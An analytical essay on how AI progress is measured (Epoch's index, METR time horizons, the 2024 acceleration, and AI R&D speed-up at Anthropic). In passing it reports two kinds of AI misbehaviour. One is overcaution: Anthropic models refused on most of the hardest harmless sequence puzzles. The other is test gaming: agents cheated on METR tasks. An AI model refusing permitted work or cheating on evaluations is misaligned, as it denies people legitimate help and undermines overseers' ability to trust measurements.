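The number of bits in a hint depends on the probability the reference model assigns to its wording. A hint with a probability of one in 1,024 counts as 10 bits. If the reference model continues a sequence without a hint and writes 256 tokens, the difficulty is 8 bits. Each extra bit doubles the upper limit on the search needed to find the answer by trying hints systematically, so the unit's meaning doesn't depend on who else has taken the test. This method can also assign a difficulty to a sequence before any leading AI model has solved it, which an item-response fit can't do reliably.

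Of 151 generated sequences, 51 passed every check with the main reference model, Qwen3-14B, including a check that no similarly simple rule gave a different continuation. Twelve AI models tried each sequence three times and had to get all of the next five terms right. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted chance of success is 50%. On the published curves, this is about 160 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

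If the scale has a true zero, changing the reference model should change only the unit, as when converting inches to centimetres. Hernández-Orallo checked this with three reference models, and the three resulting sets of abilities were close to proportional to one another. The ratio of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to Haiku's, calculated from the published curves, is about 1.8, 2.0 and 1.9 with the three reference models.

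This evidence is promising but limited. The check was an addition to the study's main questions, all three reference models are small, and two belong to one family. Simpler measures also predicted success fairly well. For example, the length in characters of the rule behind a sequence had a correlation of about −0.7 with performance. Safety filters interfered too. Anthropic's models, run without a substitute to answer refused requests, refused at least once on eight of the ten hardest sequences. The test also has no agent tasks, although Hernández-Orallo suggests extending the method to games.

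GPT-5.6 Sol leads Haiku by about 73 bits. One can describe this lead as 1.8 times the ability, or as solving problems that need up to 2⁷³ times as much search. Both are legitimate ratios of well-defined quantities, as with the earlier choice between doublings and hours for time horizons.

### The evidence that progress accelerated in 2024

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best ECI rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates the acceleration at 90% and compares it with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, which it dates to October 2024. Epoch links both accelerations to reasoning models and to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

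The earlier slope is less reliable than the later one. Epoch extended the index back to December 2021 to measure it, but cautions that values from before 2023 are very uncertain.

Ho and colleagues had found almost the same break in the original index, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after (about 8 and 16 points on today's scale). They also tested their method on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of pace within two or three months, but when the pace had not changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% under some conditions. The 2024 increase in slope, a factor of 1.95, was just below their detection threshold of 2.

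A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, compared candidate curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks, but not in its fourth measure, WeirdML. For the first three, two separate straight lines predicted best, which suggests a single change of pace. More recent ECI values are consistent with that. Epoch AI describes the rise since September 2024 as linear, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

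METR's own doubling times vary with the period and with the version of the suite. METR gives these estimates, in days:

| Period | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196, with original estimates for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. Part of the difference between the columns comes from the new tasks, which lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. METR's March 2026 correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%, which would lengthen the most recent doubling time by only a few per cent.

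*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post prompted by *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the new growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and developers could no longer scale it up so quickly. Commenters pointed out that the 80% horizons already seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after o3, although the 50% horizons had not. The two used to rise together, so the recent 50% figures may be unusually noisy.

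Noise is the main obstacle to measuring the pace of progress over short periods. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critical post about METR's chart, accepts that the trend is visible over several years but argues that it disappears over shorter periods. METR says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. If horizons double every three or four months, an error of that size equals three or four months of progress, so two successive releases can't show whether the pace has changed.

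### Which claims survive a change of scale

Changing a scale's zero or unit, as Epoch did when it moved GPT-5 from 2.65 to 150, does not affect comparisons of gains, but stretching some parts of the scale more than others does.

| Claim | New zero or unit | Any scale with the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 is ahead of o3 | survives | survives |
| Kimi K3 is at least three months behind the leading models | survives | survives |
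| Progress has been steady since late 2024 | survives | fails |
| Progress was 90% faster after April 2024 | survives | holds only close to the date of the change |
| Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice as capable as Opus 4.5 | fails | fails |

The claim about Kimi K3 still holds because it measures the gap in calendar time. In Epoch's September values, Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranks below GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April. Stretching the scale cannot change that order, though better data could. People who ask how fast AI is progressing often want to know about such lags, and a ranking is enough to measure them.

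The 90% figure is more sensitive to the choice of scale. If a model starts with a horizon of one hour and five ECI points correspond to one doubling, two years at 8 points a year bring the horizon to about 9 hours, and two more at 15 points a year bring it to nearly 600. The second gain is about 90% larger than the first in ECI points, but about 70 times as large in hours.

A sudden change of pace depends less on the choice of scale than this example suggests. If progress suddenly becomes 90% faster on one scale, it also becomes 90% faster at that moment on any other scale that stretches smoothly around that point. A gradual acceleration, however, can become a straight line on a suitable scale. The finding that two straight lines fit best is therefore some evidence that the change in 2024 was real and not just an effect of the chosen scale.

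The apparent acceleration could still be an artefact if the scale is uneven. In METR's suite, this could happen where the very short software tasks (SWAA) give way to the longer ones (HCAST). Long tasks may separate agents more sharply, since small differences compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in a row 35% of the time, while one at 95% does so 60% of the time. A steadily improving agent would then seem to speed up as it moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. The sceptic notes that the best models passed this point, at about a quarter of the suite's total score, around the time of the apparent acceleration. Epoch's index was adding many new reasoning benchmarks in the same period, so the agreement between the two measures about 2024 is weaker confirmation than it seems.

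### Growth curves that fit the past equally well

Even on METR's own scale, the existing data don't settle the shape of the trend. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) refitted version 1.1 with an item-response model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The same fit included a curve for how ability rises with release date, and Moss tried four: a straight line, which means that horizons grow exponentially; a quadratic, which makes growth speed up; a power law, which allows growth to speed up or slow down; and a curve that eventually levels off.

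All four curves predicted left-out results almost equally well, but their forecasts differ by years. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% horizon of a month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
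| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

The levelling curve almost never reaches either length. The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow, because the fit treats the human times as exact.

A METR staff member replied that the chart goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of these curves would fit the early models badly. Moss then refitted the curves to all the models, and the four still scored about the same. But none of them fits the change of pace in 2024 well, and Moss did not try two separate lines, which Epoch found fit best. The reanalysis is convincing about the limits of a single smooth curve, but it provides little evidence about whether the pace changed in 2024.

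Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. An agent with an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty for its length may have a much lower average chance across all tasks of that length, because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's fit gives an 80% horizon of 21 minutes when defined by the typical task and less than one minute when defined by the average, while METR's figure is about 15 minutes.

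This criticism held up less well. METR fits its curve to every attempt at tasks of each length, so its 80% horizon is already closer to the average, and Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) had described it as fairly unlikely that fits of this kind would move the estimates outside their intervals. A statistician who works with METR built a similar fit and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The statistician suspects that Moss's fit treated errors in experts' time estimates as real differences in difficulty. The choice of definition moves the forecast date of a one-month 80% horizon by 11 to 20 months, depending on the curve.

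### Converting index points into hours

An ECI value would be easier to interpret as a length of task. Ho and colleagues made the conversion by fitting a straight line between their ability estimates and the logarithm of METR's horizons. They used a random 60% of the AI models that had both and kept the rest to test the line, which explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). The result, with C as the ability on the original scale, is

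time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Single benchmarks mostly predicted horizons less well. The median R² was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. FrontierMath reached an R² of 0.97, but with only about ten models.

An R² of 0.85 across models from several years still allows large errors for individual models. The table compares the formula's results for seven models with those from METR's original suite, which was in use when Ho and colleagues wrote.

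| AI model | Formula (minutes) | METR (minutes) | METR ÷ formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 15 | 29 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 56 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 43 | 86 | 2.0 |
| o1 | 46 | 39 | 0.8 |
| o3 | 108 | 94 | 0.9 |
| Grok 4 | 108 | 109 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 181 | 138 | 0.8 |

The formula's estimates are too low for every Claude model here and too high for every OpenAI model. This is the pattern Epoch called "Claudiness", in which Claude models do better on agent tasks than their general score implies. Seven models are a small sample, but converting the index into hours would have put Claude Opus 4 slightly behind o1, although METR measured a horizon for Claude Opus 4 more than twice as long as o1's. METR's figure for GPT-5 later rose to 214 minutes on version 1.1, so the formula's 181 lies between METR's two measurements.

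Under the formula, the horizon doubles whenever ability rises by 0.19 units. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, so their horizon doubled about every 4.1 months. The paper gives 5 months in its main text and 4 in its footnote. The footnote's figure agrees with the formula, while 5 months would correspond to 0.45 units a year, the slow end of the estimated range.

The forecast by Ho and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the formula. They extrapolate to an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028 and give the corresponding horizon as 17 weeks. The formula converts 4.4 to about 1,920 hours, which is 11 calendar weeks or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. Adding their stated gain of 1.65 units to GPT-5's 2.65 gives 4.3, which converts to 8 calendar weeks or 33 working weeks. None of these results matches 17 weeks, and working weeks are the natural reading because METR's unit is time spent working.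 The error is small compared with the uncertainty of a three-year extrapolation, but someone who planned around 17 weeks would expect much shorter tasks than the formula implies.

Epoch AI later offered a simpler rule. When it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points seemed to correspond to about one doubling of METR's horizon. The original formula implies about 4.5 points per doubling. The 5-point rule can be checked against other models in Epoch's September 2026 table by starting from GPT-5, which has an ECI of 150 and a horizon of 214 minutes.

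| AI model | ECI | Rule | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 8 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 69 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | 81 minutes | 101 minutes |
| o3 | 147.1 | 143 minutes | 121 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 7.1 hours | about 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 17 hours | 11, 71 or over 270 hours |

The rule is accurate to within about 25% for models near GPT-5. It is less accurate for models further from GPT-5, although METR's figure for Opus 4.6 has a wide interval, and several of METR's alternative fits give between 5 and 8 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol has no single measurement to test the rule against, because the result depends on how METR counts the attempts in which the agent cheated. The ECI now includes METR's horizons among its 59 inputs, so a small part of the agreement comes from this overlap.

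The rule links the two measures of pace reasonably well. At 8 points a year, the horizon would double every seven and a half months, close to METR's long-run figure of about six and a half. At 15 points a year, it would double every four months, close to Moss's 4.3 but slower than the 89 days in METR's January table. For both the 15-point pace and the 89-day doubling time to be right, a doubling since 2024 would have to take only about 3.6 points. Either AI models have improved faster on METR's tasks than on other benchmarks, which would fit developers' focus on coding, or one of the two rates is inaccurate.

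### Anthropic's in-house index

Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI, which draws mostly on internal benchmarks, to watch for faster progress. This version has two advantages over the public index. Anthropic can add hard benchmarks before the leading models saturate the old ones, and it can include models it hasn't released, which may show a change of pace months earlier.

The purpose of measuring the pace of progress is to find out whether AI systems are speeding up AI research. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of this at Anthropic, using the company's index. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Anthropic reports a lower figure for the benchmark trend in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased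 models.

The newest models thus strongly affect the estimate, a weakness that Ho and colleagues anticipated in their simulations. A bend near the end of a series rests on a few models whose abilities are the least certain, and in the simulations a real acceleration took much longer to detect when the data were noisier. Their results suggest treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further. The claim that the pace "doubled" also depends on equal intervals, here on a scale built largely from benchmarks that the company chose.

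Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal monitoring for signs of acceleration that the public could not see. METR (2026) reviewed that report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. By November METR had seen more evidence, but according to Globaia's summary, it still said that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

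An index can't identify the cause of an acceleration. Progress might speed up because AI agents do more of the research, or because a company uses more computing power to make its models more capable. Anthropic planned a check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, which could have helped separate these explanations, but dropped it before METR reached any conclusions on it.

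## Whether the conversions hold for long, open-ended and research tasks

Some AI research work is easy for a computer to check, such as making a training program run faster, but choosing which experiment to run next or deciding whether a surprising result is real is harder to check. An agent that could do research unattended would need to do both kinds of work. The hard-to-check work often takes weeks, starts from a vague goal and depends on knowing what colleagues have already tried.

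Few of the tasks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or METR's time horizons are open-ended. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, writes that most AI benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks with results that are easy to verify. In a real workplace, it may be unclear what needs doing, goals change as people work, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good.

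### Why a scale may not extend beyond the tasks used to build it

METR's current suite can't reliably measure horizons above about 16 hours. Measuring longer horizons would require longer tasks that people can't easily split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Even a suite of month-long tasks built to METR's rules would leave out much of what people spend months doing, because METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and most work that takes months involves other people.

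Training may also improve agents faster on benchmark tasks than on open-ended work. Reinforcement learning has made AI models much better at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined and slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Automatically scored benchmarks need results that can be checked quickly, so the tasks easiest to put in a benchmark are also the easiest to train on. As with desktop and software work, a fixed multiplier could correct for a constant gap between the two kinds of work, but not for a growing one.

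### Tidy tasks and automatic scoring

METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work, and it has studied two of the differences, one of which is messiness. Among tasks of the same length, agents' success rates fell by about 8 percentage points for each extra sign of messiness. With METR's usual slope and a starting success rate of 50%, one extra sign has about the same effect as making the task take a person 45% longer, and three extra signs have about the same effect as making it take more than three times as long.

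The other difference is scoring. In follow-up work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work holistically instead of with an algorithm. Automated tests can check whether code gives the right outputs, but a reviewer also considers whether a colleague could use and maintain it.

A small difference in standards can change the horizon a lot. Suppose an agent passes the automatic tests on 60% of two-hour tasks, but a reviewer would accept only half of the work that passes. The success rate is then 30%, which lowers the 50% horizon from 3.2 hours to 45 minutes under METR's slope.

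A stricter standard can change the shape of the curve as well as its position, so a fixed correction wouldn't solve the problem. If reviewers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, an agent could never succeed more than half the time, even on one-minute tasks, so it would have no 80% horizon.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. To criticise the tasks, he draws on a list in METR's own paper of ways they differ from real work. Automatic scoring leaves little room for open-endedness or value judgements. No task requires an agent to cooperate or compete with other agents, few require it to ration a limited resource, and very few penalise mistakes.

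METR conceded much of this when it introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025). It said that AI models couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how the rapid rise in capabilities corresponded to real-world impact. Witkin's conclusion goes further than these concessions justify. Unrealistic tasks make a two-hour horizon a poor guide to what an agent can do in an office, but they make the trend misleading only if the gap between agents' performance on tidy and untidy work changes over time.

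Witkin also objects that METR's human times come from a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers. METR's own description gives this some support, since most of the people it timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Fox reports in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the paper's authors has explained why he thinks its central findings withstand criticism of the method.

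*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, treated each task's human time as uncertain instead of exactly known. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Witkin's objection to the sample is therefore much more serious for the claim that an agent has a 12-hour horizon than for the claim that horizons double every few months.

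In the reanalysis, taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's correction for noise in the human times cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third, so the two biases may largely cancel. But these estimates come from separate analyses, and nobody has made both corrections in one fit, so it is still unclear which bias is larger.

### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

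On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new round of evaluations that tested publicly available AI models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. Newsroom America reports that the updated time-horizon plot includes more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that need judgement than on coding.

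The continued growth is some evidence that the trend didn't end at the edge of the old suite, but that evidence depends on human times that are increasingly hard to measure. Timing three people on a 100-hour task would take seven and a half working weeks in total, even if all of them finished. METR already relied on rough expert estimates for most of the longest tasks in the previous suite.

ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data to check. If it did, the human times for long tasks would be too short for the kind of person METR has in mind. The strongest agents' horizons would be too low, and progress would look slower than it was. This is the only bias the reanalysis couldn't test, and it could change the doubling time.

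Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues include one appendix on such diagnostics and another on how they estimated difficulty.

The judgement tasks are harder to convert because it is unclear how to place them on a scale at all. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both results can be true if a design can clear the bar without being useful.

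Neither result yields a time horizon. A rating against a bar can show that newer models are better, but not by how much. A success rate of zero sets only an upper limit on the horizon. If a design task takes a skilled person 40 hours and an agent fails all 20 of its attempts, its true chance of success could still be as high as 14%. METR's slope would then give a horizon of about five hours, but the data would be equally consistent with a horizon of five minutes.

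In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Human time may be a misleading measure of this task's difficulty, even if METR measures it perfectly. Rating an argument presumably takes a person minutes, which would place the task near the easy end of METR's scale, alongside short programming jobs that current agents almost always complete. Desktop work raised a similar problem, but a computer could check the final state of the machine, whereas ratings of arguments can only be checked against other people's ratings, and good judges may disagree.

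METR had already begun mixing the two kinds of evidence. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before release, METR (2026) chose five tasks and had ten business days of access to the model. One task had a measurable result. It was a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another task used a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and a high score on the speedrun can't make up for poor judgement about what to work on.

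Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied AI evaluations, welcomed the more creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. A trend requires many comparable results over time, and each result takes hours of an expert's time.

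### How agents do on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe agents on work their staff want done, so they don't have to invent realistic tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
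| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The odds of success roughly tripled in seven months. But these rates are still far below the strongest agents' rates on METR's tasks of similar length. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original, more verifiable suite.

Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

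If monitoring runs and writing serving code took people equally long, the gap between 79% and 25% would be as large as the one expected from a 16-fold difference in human time at METR's slope. Monitoring may be shorter work, which would explain some of the gap. Even so, an overall horizon for "research tasks" would depend heavily on the mix of jobs researchers handed over.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart the company published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

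He compares these figures with horizons derived from the ECI using the rule of five points per doubling. The derived horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's, which implies about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's. By the same comparison, the original forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, is more than 100 times too long.

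Naam argues that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks because those are the ones a computer can score. He also thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than expected from the METR trend or the *AI 2027* scenario. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

### Whether the gap is growing

OpenAI's published success rates show why the 80% horizon is an unstable basis for that claim. The first row of the table gives the horizons from fitting METR's formula to each month's rates, with the two groups of tasks treated as single tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. The second row assumes that 15% of the tasks were impossible for any agent and gives the horizons on the rest. The third uses METR's slope of 0.6 per doubling in both months.

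| Assumption | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope free to change | 51 to 133 minutes | 5 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 15% of tasks impossible | 65 to 211 minutes | 4 months | 17 to 34 minutes | 7 months |
| METR's slope in both months | 40 to 153 minutes | 3.6 months | 8 to 31 minutes | 3.6 months |

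In the first row, the 50% horizon grew at nearly the pace of METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved, because success rose more in log-odds on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the fitted curve. The flatter curve reaches 80% only at very short lengths, well below the two-hour tasks used in the calculation. A modest share of impossible requests would also flatten the curve somewhat, since no agent can do them however short they are.

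The calculation is crude. Naam's own estimate covers a shorter period and allows for impossible tasks, so although both give 16 minutes for October, the agreement means little. The same four success rates fit an 80% horizon that doubles every four months or one that doubles every year and a half. They support Naam's claim about the size of the gap much better than the claim about its growth. Even the 34-minute figure is less than a fifteenth of the nine hours that the ECI implies.

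Several things could account for the size of the gap without any error in METR's measurements:

- **Familiarity.** METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers in the experiment described earlier. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, this difference alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to somewhere between twofold and sevenfold. Naam acknowledges the effect and puts it at up to tenfold.
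- **The standard of success.** METR's tasks have automatic checks, whereas a researcher needs a result that is usable. TechRadar notes that work which seems complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.
- **The choice of work.** Researchers decide what to give to agents, and they may keep quick, easy jobs for themselves or send agents problems on which they are stuck. METR's suite has no such filter.

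Changes in the tasks people delegate could also distort the trend, because people are likely to delegate harder ones as agents improve. Suppose half of one month's tasks are to monitor runs and half are to launch them. At OpenAI's success rates for the two jobs, agents would succeed 57% of the time. If launching grew to three quarters of the tasks, that would fall to 46%, even if no agent had become worse at either job. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October, 62% more than in September, so the mix of tasks may well have been changing.

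Messiness seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. With METR's slope, a 33-fold difference in horizons would mean that agents succeed on 16% of real tasks when the benchmark predicts 80%. If each sign of messiness lowers success by 8 points, then to explain that drop, real tasks would need about eight more of the 16 signs than METR's tasks have. Familiarity and a stricter standard of success probably explain much of the gap.

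These explanations account for the discrepancy, but they don't make the converted hours more useful for describing research. Naam is right that a manager who reads "nine hours at 80%" and gives an agent a day's work will usually be disappointed. Readers should treat an ECI value converted into hours as describing only METR-style software tasks.

OpenAI's results are less of a problem for the ECI itself. An index works as long as success on research tasks rises with ability along a curve of the same shape as on benchmark tasks, even if the research tasks are harder. If OpenAI's models improved as fast as the highest ECI score, which rises by about 15 points a year, they gained about 9 points between March and October. Treating each group of tasks as a benchmark would then give slopes of about 0.12 for the shorter tasks and 0.15 for the longer ones, between those of WeirdML (0.08) and ARC-AGI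 (0.21). Real research tasks would therefore look like ordinary benchmarks on the ECI, ones that the best models have partly solved.

This is only a consistency check, since one can fit a line to any two points. At the same pace, agents would complete half of OpenAI's four- to eight-hour tasks by early 2027. If the completion rate stalls well short of half while the ECI keeps rising, the index will have stopped tracking research work.

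### The scale behind METR's study of Anthropic

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has about doubled relies on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR is more cautious overall. It puts the true figure between 1.3 and 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and limits that estimate to well-defined tasks.

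The number matters for policy as well as forecasting. Anthropic has promised extra security and monitoring by the time its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors). Judging whether the company has reached that point depends partly on whether the AECI has equal intervals.

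METR says its estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. The estimate could also be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. OpenAI's data illustrate the concern about verifiable tasks, since in October its agents still failed at most research tasks that would take a person more than two hours, even after a year of steeply rising benchmark scores.

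The estimate depends heavily on three of the newest models, which are unreleased and score higher than any public Claude model. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the data also fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. But the alternative matters because a jump from a larger model is a one-off gain, whereas a steeper slope implies that progress will continue at the new pace. The lower figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7.

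METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own models, though it considers that share very uncertain. On the simplest reading, the pace without those models would have risen to about 1.2 times the old one instead of doubling. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Naam counters that much of the public acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

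In informal polls, Anthropic employees gave far higher estimates, saying they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. METR considered this very weak evidence. Respondents had put little effort into their answers, and a 12-fold gain on the tasks someone uses AI for needn't speed up the whole company as much. If AI did half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the researcher would finish everything less than twice as fast.

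Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even for the people who saw it, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra of METR agrees that the debate needs much more and better concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). OpenAI's success rates on its own researchers' tasks are one kind of evidence that would help. If Anthropic published such figures monthly, outsiders could check whether the doubling on its index also appears in the work the index is supposed to represent.
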